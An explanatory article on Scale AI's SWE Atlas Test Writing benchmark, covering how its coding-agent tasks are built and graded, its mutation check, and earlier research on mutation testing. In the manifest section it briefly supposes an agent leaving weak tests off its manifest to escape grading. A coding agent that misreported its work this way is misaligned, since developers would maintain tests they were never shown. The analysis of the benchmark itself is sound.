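# SWE Atlas Test Writing: Scale AI's benchmark of how well coding agents write software tests

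## What the benchmark is and why it was made

SWE Atlas Test Writing is a benchmark for AI coding agents, systems in which a language model works on software by itself. Each of its 90 tasks gives the agent a real software project that lacks some important tests, along with a short description of the behavior to test. The agent has to write the missing tests. Scale AI, an American company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, launched the benchmark with a public leaderboard in April 2026. The leaderboard carries no launch date. On Scale's blog, *Can Coding Agents Become Engineers?* (Siegel, 2026) listed Test Writing as coming soon on March 4, and *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) described it as live on May 7.

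At launch, the best agents resolved fewer than 45% of the tasks. To resolve a task, an agent must list its tests accurately, and the tests must pass on working code, fail on broken code, and cover every case that human experts marked as essential. The introduction to Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard still gives the under-45% figure as current, though it is months out of date. In the table below it, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 67%.

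### What a software test is

A software test is a small piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result. Suppose an online shop has code that works out what a customer owes. A test for it, in the programming language Python, can take three lines:

```python
def test_total_includes_shipping():
    order = Order(price=20, shipping=5)
    assert order.total() == 25
```

The first line names the test. The second creates an order for a 20-dollar item with 5 dollars of shipping. The third is the assertion, the condition that must be true for the test to pass. If a programmer later rewrites the `total` function and forgets the shipping, the function returns 20 and the test fails, ideally before any customer has paid the wrong amount. Programmers call this a regression, a fault in something that used to work. Catching regressions is a large part of why projects keep tests and rerun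 all of them after each change.

Writing a test that is worth having is much harder than writing one that passes. If the last line of the example were `assert order.total() > 0`, the test would still pass on the correct code, but it would also pass on the code that leaves out the shipping. In his May post, Siegel called weak assertions like this one the biggest failure in Test Writing. On the leaderboard itself, Scale Labs instead puts first the failure to test cases that agents should have covered, such as an order with no shipping charge or one with a discount in the shop example. A good set of tests has to avoid both failures.

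Tests also differ in how much of the software they run, and the benchmark includes three kinds. A unit test checks a single function or class in isolation, as the shop example does. An integration test checks that several pieces work together, for example that the invoice code can read an order that the order code saved to the database and arrive at the same total. An acceptance test runs the whole application the way a user would, from putting a book in the basket to receiving the confirmation email. Tests that run more of the software need more setup before the assertion, and their writer has to read more of the project to know what the correct behavior is.

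### Coding agents and scaffolds

A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers turn it into a coding agent by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and instructions. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of the tools. The model replies with a command, such as a search for every file that mentions `total`. The scaffold runs the command in the project's repository (the folder that holds the code and the record of its changes) and sends back the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. This repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit.

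Some scaffolds are commercial products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A model that runs in its own maker's product is in its "native" scaffold. Mini-SWE-agent is a minimal scaffold whose only tool is bash, the standard command line. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) used both kinds in *SWE Atlas*, the benchmark's paper. They ran the strongest models in native scaffolds to get their best performance and to reproduce what a customer would see. They ran a wider set of models in mini-SWE-agent, where every model has the same tool, so the differences come from the models.

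The scaffold can affect a model's score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 resolved 44.4% of Test Writing tasks in Codex and 40.0% in mini-SWE-agent. Siegel writes that across the suite, models in their native scaffolds explore, search and run code 1.5 to 2 times as much, and score noticeably higher. But Raghavendra and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower on Test Writing in its native scaffold, with 38.5% in Claude Code and 43.3% in mini-SWE-agent. With 90 tasks and three attempts at each, the margin of error is about six points either way, so I would not draw conclusions from either gap.

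### Why Scale looked beyond bug fixing

Most coding benchmarks measure issue resolution, in which an agent receives a bug report or feature request and changes the code to fix the bug or add the feature. The best-known is SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source repositories, including 850 from the web framework Django (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The agent has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the code, that fixes the issue and passes the project's test suite (Hazy Research, *Coding Datasets*), which the agent did not write.

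OpenAI published a 500-task version, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, and AI companies came to report scores on it routinely when they released models. In February, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) withdrew the company's support, on the grounds that some of the tests were flawed and that material from the benchmark had leaked into models' training. OpenAI recommended Scale's own SWE-Bench Pro instead, which is harder and has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit. Scale advertised the recommendation when it announced SWE Atlas in March. In July, however, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Scale has since released a second version of SWE-Bench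 Pro, and Scale Labs lists three agents scoring above 99% on it.

Raghavendra and colleagues argue that issue-resolution benchmarks have a deeper problem than faulty tasks or scores near the ceiling, which is that they cover only part of an engineer's job. Professional engineers also keep code in good order, guard against future regressions and work out how unfamiliar systems fit together. If the field treats bug fixes and new features as all of software engineering, they warn, it risks overfitting agents to that work and producing excellent "patchers" who make poor "engineers". Such an agent could leave the repository a little harder to maintain with each feature it ships. They single out test writing because it requires an agent to think like an adversary and anticipate how the code could go wrong, rather than try to satisfy checks as it does when resolving an issue.

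The launch results partly fit the argument, since models that scored above 80% on SWE-bench Verified scored below 45% on Test Writing. But the two scores aren't directly comparable. A bug fix has to pass a set of tests, while a Test Writing submission has to pass three separate checks, one of which is a list of cases that experts wrote for that task. An agent equally good at fixing bugs and writing tests could easily score lower on Test Writing.

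The claim about overfitting is harder to support. Siegel reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models more than doubled their resolve rate on Test Writing over about eight months, nearly all of it before the leaderboard opened. So agents were quickly getting better at writing tests while developers were still competing publicly on fixing issues. Perhaps developers trained them on test writing privately, or perhaps skill at fixing issues carries over to writing tests. Either way, the evidence suggests that agents' test writing was behind their issue fixing but still improving.

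Before Scale, researchers at Salesforce made the same complaint about SWE-bench when they presented a method for building test-writing agents. They added that most agents built for SWE-bench already write tests while working on a fix, but that the quality of those tests is an afterthought. They credited another benchmark, SWT-Bench, with addressing the problem. Scale's benchmark both runs the tests and checks them against an expert's checklist. Its instructions are deliberately loose, so the agent has to work out which code matters and where the tests belong.

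### The three parts of SWE Atlas

Test Writing is the middle part of a suite that Scale released over about two months. The first part, Codebase QnA, came out on March 4, 2026, and has 124 questions of the sort a new engineer might ask about an unfamiliar project. One example from Siegel's announcement is how a certain command typed in another terminal reaches the running copy of kitty, a terminal program. To answer, the agent has to trace the message through code in two languages and then run the software to confirm the route. The agent submits a written explanation and doesn't change any code.

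Test Writing followed in April with 90 tasks, which Scale drew from 11 repositories in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. The last part, Refactoring, was live by May 7 with 70 tasks. Refactoring code means reorganizing it without changing what it does, for example by moving a calculation that appears in five places into one shared function. Together, the three parts have 284 tasks from 18 open-source repositories. When the suite was complete in May, the top agents scored between 40% and 50% across it.

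Siegel describes the parts as stages of one loop, in which an engineer understands a system before changing it, confirms that its behavior holds and keeps its structure sound as it grows. The stages depend on each other, often through tests. An agent that refactors code needs tests to show that nothing has broken, and so does the person who reviews its work. But tests don't catch every problem with refactored code. Raghavendra and colleagues found that every model would pass 60% to 80% of the Refactoring tasks if running the tests were the only check. The models' scores fell well below that once a judge also looked for old definitions the agent had left behind and duplicated code it had failed to merge.

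### Who is behind it

Scale Labs, which is named on the leaderboard, is Scale AI's research arm. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) announced it on March 9, 2026 as an extension of the company's Safety, Evaluation and Alignment Lab. That lab dates from 2023 and produced several widely cited benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam. The SWE Atlas paper's fifteen authors all work at Scale.

Scale makes money from the same kind of expertise that went into the benchmark. Sacra's investor research report *Scale as Atlassian for AI* describes a business that wins customers by selling data labeled by human workers, then offers them software to inspect that data and test their models. Liu claims that Scale has the largest human evaluation operation in the industry. Both of Siegel's posts about SWE Atlas end with a sales pitch offering to match the reader's project with the right experts. A benchmark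 on which agents fall short of expert programmers also advertises data from expert programmers, which gives Scale a reason to prefer hard tasks and low scores. That does not make the scores wrong, and outsiders can repeat the work because Scale has published the tasks, the evaluation code and the instructions it gives to the judging model.

A second interest is that Meta, whose Muse models compete on the leaderboard, has held a large minority stake in Scale since June 2025. The Test Writing results don't suggest favoritism, since Muse Spark 1.1 scores 41.5%, level with the Chinese model GLM 5.2 and far behind the leaders. A Muse model ranks first on five of Scale Labs' other leaderboards, including those for legal reasoning, finance and crisis support. The Muse models may well have earned those places, but the rankings would be more credible if someone with no stake in the results reran the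 tasks.

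## How a task is written

Scale Labs hired software engineers with several years of experience to write the Test Writing tasks by hand. For each task, an engineer picks a version of a real project, finds a behavior that lacks tests, and writes a request for those tests. The engineer also prepares the material for grading the answer, including a set of correct tests.

### Choosing a project and freezing it

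Scale took the 11 repositories from SWE-Bench Pro. Scale Labs describes them as large, actively maintained codebases with complicated architectures, under licenses that make AI developers less likely to train on them. The size matters because the agent is supposed to do the reading an engineer would do. In a small program written for the benchmark, the code to test would be easy to find and there would be few project conventions to learn.

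A chart in the Scale Labs paper gives the number of tasks from each project:

| Project | What it is | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| kitty | terminal program | 14 |
| MinIO | storage server for large collections of files | 10 |
| paperless-ngx | archive for scanned documents | 10 |
| Scapy | tool for building and inspecting network traffic | 10 |
| SimpleLogin | service that hides an email address behind aliases | 10 |
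| k6 | tool for testing websites under heavy traffic | 8 |
| TruffleHog | scanner for passwords and keys left in code | 8 |
| SFTPGo | file-transfer server | 7 |
| Grafana | dashboards for monitoring computer systems | 5 |
| maddy | mail server | 4 |
| wp-calypso | the interface of WordPress.com | 4 |

The main programming language is Python in 44 tasks, Go in 38, and JavaScript or TypeScript in 8. Scale also advertises C, but the chart shows no Test Writing task with C as its main language. The C probably comes from kitty, which mixes it with Python and Go. The benchmark is therefore of little use for judging how well agents write tests for C code, and a single task would change a score for JavaScript and TypeScript by 12.5 points.

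Next, the author picks a commit, a saved version of the code, from the project's history. The task's creators put that version into a Docker container, a sealed environment that behaves the same on any machine, and install everything the software needs to build and run. Fixing the version ensures that agents attempting the task months apart work on the same code. If the code kept changing, the project's developers might add the missing tests, or rewrite a function so that a correct test from last month no longer passed.

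The creators also delete the project's commit history from the container and start a new one, because later commits could give away the answer. Scale Labs acknowledges that the solutions to Test Writing tasks are available in the projects' public repositories, so tests described as "missing" are missing from the agent's copy but may well exist in the project itself.

### Finding a gap in the tests

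Scale's task writers get to know a project's features, code and edge cases before they write a task for it. They then choose a behavior that works but lacks tests. According to Scale Labs, earlier test-writing benchmarks mostly start from a bug report, cover only Python and check only whether the agent's test reproduces the bug. Because the behavior in Scale's tasks already works, the agent doesn't get the hint that a bug report would give about what went wrong.

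Of the 90 tasks, 44 ask for integration tests, 41 for unit tests and 5 for acceptance tests. The first two groups are large enough to compare, but the acceptance group is too small because each task accounts for 20 points of its score. This is a limitation, since acceptance tests come closest to what a user will experience.

### Leaving details out of the request

Authors write requests in everyday language, the way developers talk to tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Scale calls the requests "underspecified" and contrasts them with the exact instructions in SWE-Bench Pro and in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

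Exact instructions are fairer in one respect, because an agent that is given the function, the inputs and the expected results knows what counts as success, and a failure is clearly its own. But they also leave the agent less of the job to do. In the online shop from the previous section, an agent told to "check that a 20-dollar order with 5 dollars of shipping comes to 25 dollars" has little to do except turn the sentence into code. If the request is "Our order totals need better tests", the agent has to discover that discounts exist, that some orders ship free, and which file holds the project's order tests. People who hand test writing to an agent usually want it to take care of those things too.

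The agent can't ask what the task's author meant, because every task consists of a single message. Scale has left conversations with follow-up questions to future work. A new colleague given a vague request would probably ask about it before writing tests. Scale Labs reports that agents occasionally tested a different scenario from the one the author intended, and attributes this to the agents misunderstanding the code. But a careful engineer might also have misread some of those requests.

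The published examples are less vague than the word "underspecified" suggests. They list each scenario to cover, but mostly leave out where the tests belong, which of the project's helper functions to use and what values to expect. This seems a reasonable compromise. The agent is told roughly what to cover, so it is fair to mark it down for missing a scenario, but it still has to read the project to work out how to write the tests.

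### What goes with the request

The author adds a run script, a short program that runs the project's tests. The agent receives the script with the request, and the grading software uses the same one, so the agent can check before submitting whether its tests run in the grading setup. Without a shared script, good tests could fail because the agent and the grader started them differently.

The author also writes or assembles reference tests, which are a correct solution to the task. The author uses them to prove that the task has a solution and to try out the grading. None of the three grading checks compares the agent's tests with the reference tests, since engineers can test the same behavior in many ways.

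For the second of those checks, the author prepares a code-breaking patch, a set of edits that replaces the bodies of the functions under test with stubs. The grader uses it to see whether the agent's tests fail when the code no longer works. The author chooses these functions by hand and has to anticipate which ones any sensible answer to the request would exercise, even an answer that looks nothing like the reference tests.

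The rubric, a checklist for an LLM judge, is written last. A Test Writing task has 17.1 rubric items on average. Scale wants each item to be specific, cover only one point and make sense without outside knowledge. "The tests are thorough" would fail all three requirements. The must-have items list the cases the tests have to cover, while the nice-to-have items check where the tests are and how well they fit the project's style.

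### An example from k6

The appendix to Scale's paper includes one Test Writing task, without the text of its run script. The task is about k6, a tool that simulates many people using a website at once to test whether the site can cope. Each simulated person is called a "virtual user". A script sets out what that person does, such as opening a page and waiting half a second, and one run through it is called an "iteration". A part of k6 called an executor assigns each iteration to a virtual user and sets when it runs.

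The task is about the SharedIterations executor. Grafana's *Shared iterations*, a page of k6's documentation, gives an example with 200 iterations, 10 virtual users and a 30-second time limit. Each user takes another iteration when it finishes one, until none are left, so one user might run 50 and another only 10. A second executor, PerVUIterations, gives every user the same number. In Grafana's example of it, each of the 10 users runs exactly 20 iterations, and any user that finishes early sits idle.

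The request is about 120 words long. It states that the SharedIterations code works but needs better integration tests, and asks for four scenarios:

1. The executor completes all the iterations it was set to run. This is the baseline, and an executor that stopped at 199 out of 200 should fail the test.

2. One virtual user becomes slow and the others pick up its work. Suppose nine users need 0.1 seconds for an iteration and the tenth needs 0.5. If they share 200 iterations, the slow user runs 5, the others run 21 or 22 each, and everything is finished after 2.5 seconds. With PerVUIterations, the slow user would have to run its full 20, which would take 10 seconds. The request asks for the slow user's exact count and tells the agent to follow the project's existing test patterns.

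3. The executor reports the iterations it had to drop. According to Grafana's *Dropped iterations*, this executor drops iterations when it reaches its time limit before all of them have finished. If a site responds so slowly that k6 never gets to 50 of the 200, k6 should add those 50 to a counter called `dropped_iterations`. Otherwise, someone reading the results could mistake an incomplete run for a complete one.

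4. Iterations get the right numbers when k6 splits the work into segments, for example across several machines. As Grafana's *k6/execution* explains, each iteration has a number, counted from zero, that no other iteration in the scenario shares, even on another machine. A script can use the number to pick a different customer account for every iteration. With six iterations and two machines, one machine might get numbers 0, 2 and 4 and the other 1, 3 and 5. If both started from 0, they would log in to the same accounts.

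The request doesn't specify which file to edit, how many virtual users to simulate or how to slow one of them down. The agent has to work these out from the code and from tests of similar executors. In the paper's record of GPT-5.4 working on the task, the model first searched for both executors by name and for existing tests of them. It then looked up how k6 assigns iteration numbers, so it could predict the exact sequence for each segment. After writing its tests, it ran only the new ones. Its baseline test checks that the executor ran 100 iterations and dropped none.

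Around the author's request, Scale puts a standard set of instructions. They tell the agent to explore the repository, find the relevant code, identify edge cases and possible errors, write the tests and run them. The agent then hands in two things, the tests themselves, which it adds to the repository, and a manifest. For the k6 task, the body of the manifest could look like this:

```
- file: lib/executor/shared_iterations_test.go
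  tests:
    - TestSharedIterationsRun
    - TestSharedIterationsRunVariableVU
    - TestSharedIterationsDropped
    - TestSharedIterationsSegments
```

GPT-5.4 chose the first two names. The manifest must list every test the agent added or changed, and no others. The grader needs this list because a project like k6 already has many tests, and only the agent's should count toward its grade.

The rubric for this task has 14 items. Five are must-haves, one for each of the four scenarios and one for the slow user's exact count. The other nine include whether the tests are in the `lib/executor` folder and whether they reuse the `setupExecutorTest` helper function.

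### Reviewing the tasks

A task's author must supply a reference solution that passes every check before the task can move forward. This catches some mistakes, such as a run script that doesn't work or a patch that is meant to break the code but doesn't change its behavior. It can't show that the request is clear, because the author knows the rubric. A stricter trial would give a second engineer the request without the rubric and see whether that person's tests passed. Scale doesn't report having done this, so there is no human score to compare with the agents' scores.

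While authors write a task, language-model agents check it for problems in the same environment. The authors also have several LLM judges grade against the rubric to see whether the judges agree, and Scale Labs requires them to make sure the task is hard enough. Selecting for difficulty is common in benchmarks, but it partly explains the low scores at launch. A random sample of the tests that k6's developers need might well be easier to write.

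A separate quality-control team then reviews the finished task. After that, three experts independently audit the request, the grading setup and the rubric. Scale removes any rubric item that at least two of them find invalid, ambiguous or over-prescriptive. An item is over-prescriptive if it demands something that only the reference solution happens to do. In the shop example, "tests the total with a 20-dollar order" would be over-prescriptive, because a 30-dollar order would work just as well.

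Under majority voting, one fussy reviewer can't remove reasonable items, but an item that only one reviewer considers unfair also stays. An agent has to meet every must-have item, so one unfair item can make a good submission fail. The k6 rubric may contain an example. One must-have item requires the test to check the slow user's count "using assert.Equal", a function from a Go testing library. The request calls for an exact count but never mentions that function. The library's `require.Equal` function makes the same comparison and stops the test immediately if it fails. An agent that used it would have done what was requested, but a judge that took the item literally would fail the submission. Scale hasn't published how many items the experts removed or how often they disagreed, so it is hard to tell how many similar items remain.

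### What Scale has made public

Besides publishing the tasks and the means of grading them, Scale has put the tasks on the public hub of Harbor, the software it uses to run agents in containers, where Scale AI lists the set as being in its second revision. Anyone who has Harbor and access to a model can start a run with one command:

```
harbor run -d scale-ai/swe-atlas-tw
```

Scale has not released the manual that its task writers used, which Scale Labs says contains proprietary procedures, details of access controls and private templates. These are plausible reasons for a company that sells this kind of work to withhold the manual, but they don't obviously apply to the rules for writing a request or choosing must-have items, which Scale could publish separately. Outsiders can open any task and argue that an item is unfair, but they can't check whether the task's writer followed Scale's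 rules.

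## Checking that the tests fail when the code is broken

The manifest and mutation checks deal with the tests an agent wrote, while the rubric check deals mainly with the tests the agent left out.

### The manifest check

The agent saves its manifest to `/logs/agent/manifest.txt`, where the grading software looks for it. The instructions specify how to write each test's name. For example, a Python test in a class is written as `TestClass.test_method`. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reads the manifest alongside the agent's changes to the repository and decides whether the list is accurate.

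Scale Labs reports that most models write very clear manifests and that very few tasks fail the check that compares the manifest with the code. The check still matters because the mutation check runs only the tests listed in the manifest. Without that comparison, an agent that wrote ten tests and suspected three were weak could leave those three off the manifest and be graded on the other seven, while the project's developers would still have to maintain all ten.

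### Running the tests twice

The mutation check takes its name from mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s in which programmers damage a program on purpose to see whether its tests fail. In SWE Atlas it has three steps:

1. The grader runs every test on the manifest against the unmodified code. All of them must pass.
2. The grader applies the task's code-breaking patch, which puts the stubs in place.
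3. The grader runs the same tests again. All of them must now fail.

The run on working code filters out tests that don't compile, expect the wrong result or depend on something missing from the container. Because the project's current behavior counts as correct in this run, a test that exposed a real bug in the project would fail.

The `total` function from the online shop shows what happens after the patch. The working version adds the shipping to the price:

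```python
def total(self):
    return self.price + self.shipping
```

A stub keeps the function's name and inputs but drops the calculation:

```python
def total(self):
    return 0
```

A test that expects 25 dollars now gets 0 and fails, as it should.

The SWE Atlas paper calls this replacement a "skeleton swap". Task authors write the stubs by hand. One of the paper's examples returns `true` whatever the input, and another raises an error with the message "Not implemented". A test counts as failing on the stub if its assertion is false or if it crashes before reaching one. Task authors also have to make sure the project still compiles with the stub in place. In Go, for example, an unused import stops a package from compiling, and then even an empty test would count as failing.

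A submission fails if even one of its tests still passes on the stub, even if all the others fail as they should. Scale Labs made the rule this strict to keep out extraneous tests, since a test that still passes after the relevant code is gone may well be testing something that nobody asked for.

### The mail rule in paperless-ngx

Paperless-ngx, the archive for scanned documents, can also collect documents from an email inbox. The user sets a rule for which messages to process and what to do with them afterwards, such as marking them as read, deleting them or moving them to another folder. For one Test Writing task, the author replaced the entire body of `handle_mail_rule`, the function that carries out the rule, with `return 0`.

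GPT-5.4 wrote a test for an inbox whose messages had already been seen. The function should leave such messages alone, so the test asserted that it returned 0, that a call counter was 0 and that the inbox still held two messages. A function that does nothing also meets all three conditions, so the test passed on the stub and the submission failed.

The reference tests use inboxes in which the rule has work to do. The values come from Scale Labs, except those for the stub in the last two rows, which follow from its doing nothing:

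| Test | Before the function runs | After, on working code | After, on the stub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4: messages already seen | 2 messages, 0 calls | 2 messages, 0 calls | 2 messages, 0 calls |
| Reference: mark unread messages as read | 0 calls | 2 calls | 0 calls |
| Reference: delete messages | 3 messages | 1 message | 3 messages |

In the reference tests, working code changes some state and the assertions check for that change, but in GPT-5.4's test, working code produces no change to check for.

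### Weak assertions and long lists of tests

When Scale's researchers went through the top models' mutation failures, they kept finding tests that looked comprehensive but had assertions so weak that they also passed on the broken code. In the shop example, a typical weak assertion would be `assert order.total() is not None`, which passes whether the function returns 25 or the stub returns 0.

An agent can end up with tests like this because it runs them on working code before submitting, where a weak assertion passes as easily as a strong one. To find the weakness, the agent would have to deliberately break the code, rerun the tests and then restore the code. The standard instructions don't suggest this, though it takes just a few commands. They only tell the agent to run its tests and make sure they pass and "correctly verify the expected behavior".

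Scale Labs also found a strong positive correlation between how many tests a model wrote and how often it failed the mutation check. Siegel describes the approach of the models that did worse as "volume over precision". When the leaderboard opened, GPT-5.4 wrote the fewest tests and had the highest score of any model in the mini-SWE-agent scaffold.

Some of this correlation would appear even if every agent's tests were equally good, though, because an agent that writes more tests has more chances to fail the check. Suppose each test has a 97% chance of failing on the stub, independently of the others. The chance that all of them fail is then 86% for an agent that submits five tests and 54% for one that submits twenty.

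Scale could settle the matter by publishing, for each model, the share of individual tests that still pass when a stub replaces the code. Until then, the finding is useful for scoring well on the benchmark but is weaker evidence about what developers should want. A developer might prefer nineteen good tests and one useless one to five good tests, although they would have to read and maintain all twenty.

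### Where the idea comes from

Mutation testing normally uses much smaller changes than a stub. A tool makes a copy of the program, called a mutant, with one artificial fault. In the shop, it might turn the plus sign in `total` into a minus sign, so that the 20-dollar order with 5 dollars of shipping comes to 15. The assertion `order.total() == 25` then fails, which is called killing the mutant. If the test had only the weaker assertion `order.total() > 0`, it would still pass and the mutant would survive. The tool repeats this with many mutants and reports the percentage killed, called the mutation score.

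Programmers seldom type a minus for a plus, but the technique's founders had two reasons for thinking that tests that kill such mutants would also help catch real bugs. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, assumed that a competent programmer who understands the task will write a program that is correct or close to correct, so small faults are the ones to look for. The second reason is the "coupling effect", which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) described in *Hints on Test Data Selection*: in many cases, tests that uncover simple errors are also good at uncovering much more complex ones.

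Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, they isolated the developers' fix and built pairs of test suites that differed only by the test that exposed the fault. A fault counted as coupled to mutants if adding that test also killed more of them. Using 230,000 mutants, they found coupling for 73% of the faults, which makes mutants a decent substitute for most real faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutants. The remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants at all, so a team that relied on mutants alone would get no warning about faults like these.

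The same experiment shows that tests can run faulty code without revealing the fault. Programmers often judge tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. In 258 of the 480 pairs of test suites, the test that exposed the fault did not increase coverage, because the older tests had already executed the same statements, but with inputs or assertions that did not reveal the fault. Just and colleagues found that a suite's success at detecting mutants predicted its success at detecting real faults better than coverage did.

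They also tried three programs that write tests automatically, and the results support Scale's point about volume better than the leaderboard correlation does. JCrasher, which looks for inputs that crash a program, produced suites of almost 48,000 tests on average, but only 0.6% of its suites detected the real fault. EvoSuite, which aims for coverage or for killing mutants, averaged 68 tests per suite, and 22% of its suites detected the fault. Most faults don't make a program crash, so adding more tests helps very little if they have no assertions about the result.

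### Removing whole functions

Ordinary mutation testing is slow because the tool must rerun the relevant tests for every mutant. It also produces some mutants that no test could kill. For instance, a function that returns the larger of two numbers gives the same answer whether it compares them with `>` or `>=`. No general method exists for recognizing these "equivalent" mutants, and they lower the scores of good tests.

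In *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) dealt with both problems by removing the whole body of a function at once, as SWE Atlas does. This "extreme mutation" needs at most two mutants per function, and few of them are equivalent to the original. Their example is a small class that stores a number, starting at 0. One function adds to the number and another reports whether it is even. The test adds 6 and asserts that the result is even. It executes every line of the class, so coverage is 100%. But if the function that adds is empty, the number stays at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes. The mail test in paperless-ngx has the same flaw. They call a function "pseudo-tested" if tests execute it but none of them fails when its body is removed.

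Among 14 open-source Java projects, the average share of pseudo-tested functions was 11% in those with unit tests and 35% in those with system tests, which run the complete software and check the end result. The share also varied far more among the projects with system tests, from 6% to 71%. A system test executes a great deal of code, much of which has no effect on the result that the assertion checks. Agents that write integration and acceptance tests for SWE Atlas face the same difficulty, so the mutation check is probably most useful for those tasks.

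Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the experiment on 21 Java projects with more than 28,000 functions and found pseudo-tested ones in every project. But when they went through 101 examples with the developers of three projects, the developers thought only 30 were worth more testing. A tool that stubs out every function in a project will therefore report many gaps that developers don't think are worth filling. SWE Atlas should report fewer of these because an engineer picks which functions to break to fit the request.

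Niedermayr and colleagues had called a function "tested" if at least one test failed without it. Vera-Pérez and colleagues preferred "required", because the failing test shows only that the tests check at least one of the function's effects. This distinction matters for reading Scale's results. Suppose a checkout function works out the total, records the sale and emails a receipt. If the only test checks the total, it will fail when a stub replaces the function, but the shop could stop sending receipts without any test failing.

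For this reason, researchers treat extreme mutation as a compromise. *Descartes* (2018), which presents a tool for extreme mutation, places it between coverage, which assesses only the tests' inputs, and full mutation testing, which also assesses their assertions but requires a great deal of computation. According to *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021), an industrial case study, using so many fewer mutants gives a less detailed picture of where the tests are weak.

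### Good tests that fail the check

Unlike this research, SWE Atlas uses a single code-breaking patch per task and requires every test to fail on it. For a function that returns a number, Niedermayr and colleagues try two stubs, one that returns 0 and one that returns 1, and count the function as tested if any test fails on either.

Scale Labs justifies the check by arguing that a test suite that covers the intended behavior must fail when a function is reduced to a stub. This is true of the suite as a whole, but not of every test in it. Some good tests confirm that a function leaves something unchanged, and these can pass on a stub because a stub changes nothing.

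GPT-5.4's mail test is arguably one of them. If a faulty update made paperless-ngx process old messages again every time it checked the inbox, users' archives would fill up with duplicates, and a test like GPT-5.4's could catch the fault. In their analysis of rubric failures, Scale's researchers complain that agents rarely test what a function should not do or what should stay unchanged. An agent that wrote a separate test for each such case could satisfy the rubric but fail the mutation check.

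Whether it fails depends on the stub that the task's author happened to write. Scale hasn't published a breakdown by type of stub, so the outcomes below come from reasoning through the rules:

| What the test does | Stub that returns 0 | Stub that raises an error |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the function and asserts nothing | Still passes | Fails |
| Asserts only that nothing changed | Still passes | Fails |
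| Asserts that something changed | Fails | Fails |
| Asserts that bad input causes an error | Fails | May still pass |

If the stub raises an error, an agent could pass the mutation check with tests that contain no assertions, and only the rubric could catch them. If the stub returns 0 instead, the check rejects those tests, but it also rejects sound tests that confirm nothing happens. The last row is a problem for tests that accept any error, because they pass whether the error message is the project's own or the stub's "Not implemented".

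A stub that always returns `true` causes a similar problem. Suppose the function checks whether a password is correct. A test that it rejects a wrong password will fail on this stub, but a test that it accepts the right one will pass. An agent that wrote both tests would fail the task, even though writing both is good practice.

The reference tests prove that at least one solution passes this check. But the agent never sees the stub, and the standard instructions don't mention that each test must fail on broken code. The instructions call for edge cases and error conditions, and many of the "nothing should happen" tests come from that request.

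An agent can protect itself by putting both kinds of assertion into one test. Here is a simplified version for a mail rule that deletes messages after processing them, with one unread message in the inbox and one that the user has already read:

```python
def test_rule_deletes_only_unread_mail():
    inbox = Inbox(unread=["invoice"], read=["old letter"])
    handle_mail_rule(inbox)
    assert "invoice" not in inbox
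    assert "old letter" in inbox
```

If the function is a stub that does nothing, the invoice stays in the inbox and the first assertion fails. If a faulty version deleted every message, the second assertion would fail instead. The password tests can share a test function in the same way, with one assertion for the right password and one for the wrong one.

Combining them makes failures harder to diagnose. Many programmers prefer one behavior per test because the name of the failing test then shows what went wrong. A test also stops at its first failed assertion, so a second problem stays hidden until someone fixes the first. In the mail example, the combined version is arguably still the better test, because it shows that the function ran and picked the right one of the two messages. In the password example, the main reason to combine them is to satisfy the grader.

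### Faults smaller than a missing function

Scale Labs concedes that the mutation check is "a coarse necessary signal" and leaves patches with subtler regressions to future work. In the shop example, the weak assertion `order.total() > 0` fails on the stub that returns 0, so a submission containing that assertion would pass the mutation check. But the assertion would miss a forgotten shipping charge, which is a more common mistake than emptying a whole function.

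*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much harder subtle faults are to catch. It takes 800 problems from existing issue-resolution benchmarks, 500 in Python and 300 in nine other languages. For each problem, the agent writes tests or repairs a test suite that misses the problem. The researchers then run those tests against 2,636 mutants of the correct solutions, each with a fault that resembles a programmer's mistake.

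Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the mutants, working as an agent inside each repository. It could change only the files that the correct solution had changed. Each mutant had to compile and fail at least one of the original problem's tests, which ensured that a test could catch it. The model then wrote ten test suites for each problem, and the researchers ranked the mutants by how many of those suites they passed. They kept the mutants in the top half that had passed more than three.

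One of their examples involves a program that collects items and sends them off in batches of 50. The mutant changes "50 or more" to "more than 50":

```python
# Original
if len(current_batch) >= 50:
    flush_batch()

# Mutant
if len(current_batch) > 50:
    flush_batch()
```

Tests with 10 or 60 items would pass on the mutant, and only a test with exactly 50 would fail. If the mutant had been an empty stub instead, the test with 60 items would have been enough to reveal the fault. Other mutants register the same listener twice, so one event triggers two reactions, or make a function that should only check a user's data delete part of it.

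Sun and colleagues compared these agent-written mutants with two simpler kinds, using tests that seven models had written from scratch. On average, the models' tests caught 71% of the mutants that a tool had made by applying fixed rules, such as swapping one operator for another. They caught 55% of the mutants that a language model wrote from a few examples without exploring the repository, and 40% of the agent's. The agent's mutants also separated the models better. Six of the seven models scored between 72% and 76% on the rule-based mutants, but between 33% and 64% on the agent's.

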